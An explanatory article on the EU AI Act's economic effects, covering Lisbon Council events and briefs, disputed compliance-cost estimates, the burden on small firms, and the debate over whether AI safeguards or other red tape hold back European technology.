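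A roundtable in December 2024 dealt with the use of AI in business. The Lisbon Council's *Seizing Europe’s Competitive Edge with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says it was held because only 8% of European businesses had adopted AI and Europe invested about a tenth as much in it as the United States. David Abecassis of Analysys Mason, a consultancy, presented data on the obstacles companies face. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, warned that regulation without investment and incentives "could suffocate technological innovation", and added that the digital space "cannot be a lawless frontier". The other named speakers came from companies, business associations, the Commission and the Danish government, with none from consumer or civil-rights groups.

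The next roundtable, on AI safety in practice, took place in February 2025, the month the Act's first bans began to apply. According to the Lisbon Council's *Walking the Talk* (2025), the speakers included Nikki Pope of Nvidia, which is one of the think tank's donors, and Kilian Gross, who headed the unit for AI regulation in the Commission's AI Office. The Lisbon Council reported that Mimmi Gersbro-Sundler of the drug company Novo Nordisk asked for health and AI rules to be consistent with each other. Companies in other regulated industries have since made the same complaint.

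Hofheinz's last event, the Scaling Europe Summit, followed in April, organised by Stripe and the Lisbon Council. The Council's *How Startups and Scaleups Can Grow a Competitive Online Economy* (2025) describes his interview with Stripe's John Collison. It reports that Collison talked about Stripe's rise and about policies for Europe's online economy, but it doesn't give Hofheinz's questions or opinions.

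### "When Europe Scales"

At the summit, the Lisbon Council launched a policy brief, *When Europe Scales*, whose subtitle calls good regulation "more important than ever". The think tank credits the brief to its research department. Henning (2025), in *EU soll ihre Tech-Regeln vom Finanzsektor abschreiben*, an article for a German briefing service, names David Osimo, Vittoria Barbieri and Cristina Moise as the authors.

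Osimo and his co-authors argue that European technology is doing better than its reputation suggests. The sector's value has grown sixfold in ten years, and the number of unicorns, start-ups worth at least €1 billion, has grown more than tenfold. Their model is financial technology, which they say is the one field where Europe has produced more unicorns than China. They give EU regulation much of the credit. A financial firm with a licence in one member state can offer its services in the others with few extra requirements. Common payment standards gave start-ups a shared infrastructure for products such as digital wallets. A 2015 directive required banks to open their account data and payment systems to other companies.

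The financial technology rules helped new firms enter a market. The AI Act's high-risk duties add work before a product can go on sale, so the success of financial technology doesn't show that those duties are good for growth. The Act most resembles the financial technology rules in giving companies one set of AI rules for the whole EU.

The choice of payments as the example also suited the brief's sponsor, Stripe, which is a payments company. Stripe's entry on Lobbying.ie, the Irish lobbying register, describes the brief as "published with the support of Stripe". A brief about medical devices might have been less favourable to EU rules, though the sponsorship doesn't make the history wrong.

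Most of the recommendations concern barriers between member states. The authors want simpler VAT payments, easier hiring across borders, and "EU Inc.", a company form valid throughout the EU. They warn that member states took 40 years to agree on the existing European company form. They also want new laws to include programming interfaces so that software can do some of the compliance work. Henning reports no proposal to repeal or weaken the AI Act.

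Hofheinz's successors and other authors wrote everything the Lisbon Council has published since April 2025. A June 2025 brief by the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais criticised one part of the Act. Preiss (2025) explains in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* that the Act tries to apply EU copyright rules to AI training done outside the EU, although copyright law is territorial. Companies therefore face legal uncertainty.

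In March 2026, the Lisbon Council think tank rejected the idea that Europe is a "regulatory museum". Its *Making European Science Flourish in the AI Age* (2026) counts "trusted governance frameworks" among Europe's strengths. Another brief, described in the think tank's *Newsletter Vol. 23 No.1* (2026), recommends technology that lowers compliance costs, especially for small firms.

### What compliance costs

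The best-known estimate of the Act's total cost is €31 billion, from a 2021 study by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Researchers at CEPS, a research institute in Brussels, disputed it. Five years later, the figure still appeared in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), an article by Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who directs the technology industry's trade association DIGITALEUROPE. Her text doesn't mention €31 billion. It gives her association's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year, which would take more than nine years to add up to €31 billion.

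Both numbers are forecasts, because the high-risk duties haven't started. They depend heavily on how many systems will be high-risk, what compliance will cost for each, and how much of the work companies would have done anyway.

The first assumption matters greatly because doubling the number of high-risk systems roughly doubles the total cost. Since the Commission expected most AI systems to stay unregulated, a forecast that applies the cost of high-risk duties to all AI spending would be far too high.

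For the cost per company, Bonefeld-Dahl takes the example of a firm with 50 workers that makes a high-risk AI tool for an industry such as machinery or medical devices:

| Cost to the firm | Amount | Source she gives |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, lower figure | €320,000 | European Commission study, 2021 |
| At the start, upper figure | €600,000 | German AI Association, 2025 |
| Every year afterwards | up to €150,000 | none |

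The upper figure looks inflated. According to her footnote, it consists of €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. She therefore counts a yearly expense as half of the starting cost, then adds further yearly costs. Without the operating costs, the upper figure falls to a little over €300,000, about the same as the lower one. That is still a lot of money for a firm of that size.

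The amount of new compliance work depends on the industry. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil-society groups about the Act in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The German online bank N26 told them the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with risk-management rules the bank already follows. Empion, which makes hiring software, said it had always considered the kind of documentation the Act requires part of good engineering.

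Because of this overlap, a bank's extra costs should be lower than those of a firm in an unregulated industry. But N26 saw the overlap mainly as a nuisance, since its staff would have to document the same work twice. The EU could avoid this duplication without weakening anyone's protection, for example by accepting one set of documents for both laws. Tiplu, a medical software company, similarly wanted the body that already checks its products to add the AI requirements to its checklist.

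DIGITALEUROPE wrote its estimates as an advocate. When Bonefeld-Dahl published hers in March 2026, the EU was negotiating the Digital Omnibus, and she was asking for the postponement that companies got in July. Even so, her figures suggest the Act is a fairly small part of the regulatory burden. She puts the cost of EU cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion a year, about 18 times the cost of the Act.

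### The burden on small firms

Much of the cost is fixed, because a high-risk system needs risk management and documentation whether its maker employs 50 people or 5,000. The starting cost of €320,000 comes to €6,400 per worker in the smaller firm and €64 in the larger one.

The companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed described the same problem. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana Technologies, said that a start-up with a high-risk product must hire a regulatory officer from the start, alongside its chief technology officer. Large companies already had compliance departments, and some had begun to build the Act into their management systems. The entrepreneur Carsten Kraus described small clients who didn't know whether they were allowed to use a camera that stops a machine when it detects a certain facial expression.

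The study used 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants in September and October 2025, so it can't show how common these problems are. The German AI Association, the source of the €600,000 figure, also supported the study. But the basic claim about small firms doesn't need a large sample, because a fixed cost is always a larger share of revenue for a company with less revenue.

It is hard to say how many small firms will have to pay compliance costs. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, expects high-risk uses to be a small minority and doesn't consider the duties on other applications a serious barrier for small companies. But a start-up that makes hiring software may need to raise money just to comply.

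Late enforcement is also unfair to companies that prepare early. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at Empion, told Hacker and colleagues that these companies are at a disadvantage because others ignore the law while there is no authority to enforce it. The postponement in July 2026 probably increased the disadvantage for firms that had spent money to meet the original deadline.

### Whether the Act slows European AI

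Critics often point to how few European companies use AI. Meyers cites a Eurostat figure of 13.48%, published in January 2025. The Lisbon Council had given a figure of 8% a month earlier without naming a source, so the difference between the two numbers isn't evidence of rapid growth.

The Eurostat figure is weak evidence of the Act's effects, because it was published before any of the Act's duties applied. At most, it could reflect companies holding back because they expected the law. The wider gap is also much older than the Act. Meyers notes that computers and the internet produced a productivity boom in American services from the 1990s onwards, which Europe missed. Services make up 70% of the European economy.

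But companies can change their plans before a law applies, and there is some evidence that they did. Hacker and colleagues heard of firms that avoided high-risk products, customers who hesitated to buy, longer development times and sceptical investors. Meyers adds that technology companies occasionally delayed or paused AI features in Europe at least partly because of the Act. Zerhusen described strong hesitation among users, but said it wasn't stopping deals because her company could answer customers' concerns. A slowdown should show up early at her company, since the Act lists hiring as a sensitive use.

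Bonefeld-Dahl gives the example of a manufacturer that developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, because animals kept setting off the safety barriers at a factory and shutting down production at night. The manufacturer abandoned the project after looking at what the Act would require, including documentation, bias evidence and security tests.

Estimates of compliance costs leave out this kind of loss. But her list of requirements also includes data protection impact assessments, which come from the GDPR. A camera that mistakes a worker for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running, so some testing before use seems reasonable. The example would be stronger if it showed that the required tests went beyond what a careful manufacturer would do anyway.

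Her other example is less convincing. Employees of a large carmaker use an AI platform to create 300 small apps a week, and she warns that each could count as a new generative AI model. But an app like this is normally a system, not a model, so the company would mainly need to check for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants.

Bonefeld-Dahl also writes that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20%. She puts the EU's current share of world AI investment at 7.5%. If both figures are right, the Act would cut that share to about 6%. That would be a serious loss, but Europe was already far behind before the Act.

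Much of the hesitation companies report comes from uncertainty. They told Hacker and colleagues that they didn't know which risk category their product belonged to, who would inspect them, or who was responsible after one company modified another's model. Clear guidance and finished standards could remove some of this hesitation without changing the Act's requirements. Most of the companies still supported the Act's aims, and the software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones.

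Meyers is less optimistic about simplification. He thinks the real burden will probably come from the Act's substantive requirements for AI companies, while the reforms under discussion when he wrote in 2025 mostly concerned reporting and administration. He also sees two sources of uncertainty that guidance may not resolve. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, which could ruin the business case for a product that investors had expected to escape the strict rules. National authorities may also interpret the same broad requirements differently, as happened with the GDPR. A start-up would then lose much of the benefit of a single European law.

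### Red tape or AI safeguards

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, and Sten Tamkivi, a start-up investor and former Skype executive, think critics are blaming the wrong rules. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (2025), they compare what it takes to start a company in different countries. In Estonia, it takes ten minutes online and costs about €200. In Belgium, the founder pays more than €1,000 in notary fees, has to attend meetings in person to open a bank account, and may wait weeks. In Greece or Italy, it can take months. EU-level rules are the same in all four countries, so they can't explain the difference.

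Expanding across borders is even harder, because each country has its own rules on hiring and raising capital. Uuk and Tamkivi also blame shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a culture that avoids risk. Their argument is close to that of *When Europe Scales*. Tamkivi later spoke at the Lisbon Council's next start-up summit (*Scaling Europe Summit 2026*, 2026).

Uuk and Tamkivi mainly defend the safety rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models. They write that only about ten companies worldwide build such models, and that firms like Google and Meta can easily afford independent safety tests. They cite a survey in which 62% to 87% of experts agreed that outside assessment helps reduce large-scale risks, though Uuk's institute helped run the survey.

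This is a good reply to large companies that ask for weaker rules in the name of European start-ups. It doesn't answer Bonefeld-Dahl, whose example is a 50-person firm that makes AI for machinery or medical devices. The Act has separate rules for the two kinds of company, so the EU could lighten the duties of small manufacturers without changing the safety tests for large models. But the two groups are still connected, because if Google delays an AI feature in Europe, small firms that wanted to use it have to wait too.

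The evidence favours Uuk and Tamkivi on the larger question of what holds Europe back. Meyers, who criticises parts of the Act, also concludes that other factors seem to matter much more than regulation for the EU's weak growth. The Brussels Times' *Fintech under regulatory pressure* cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers within the EU's services market are equivalent to tariffs of more than 100%. Economists usually infer such figures from how little countries trade with each other, so the figures can also reflect differences in language and taste. Even much lower barriers would be a serious obstacle for a software company.

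Bonefeld-Dahl's own numbers also support this. She cites an estimate that overcomplicated rules of all kinds could cost the EU around €500 billion a year, and the €3.3 billion for the AI Act is less than 1% of that. Her association reached the €500 billion figure by scaling up a 2014 estimate, so it is very rough.

Better evidence on the high-risk duties will not be available until after December 2027. Researchers could then compare companies that make hiring or credit-scoring software with companies that make similar products outside the high-risk list. Even then, the effect may appear slowly because systems already on sale are exempt.
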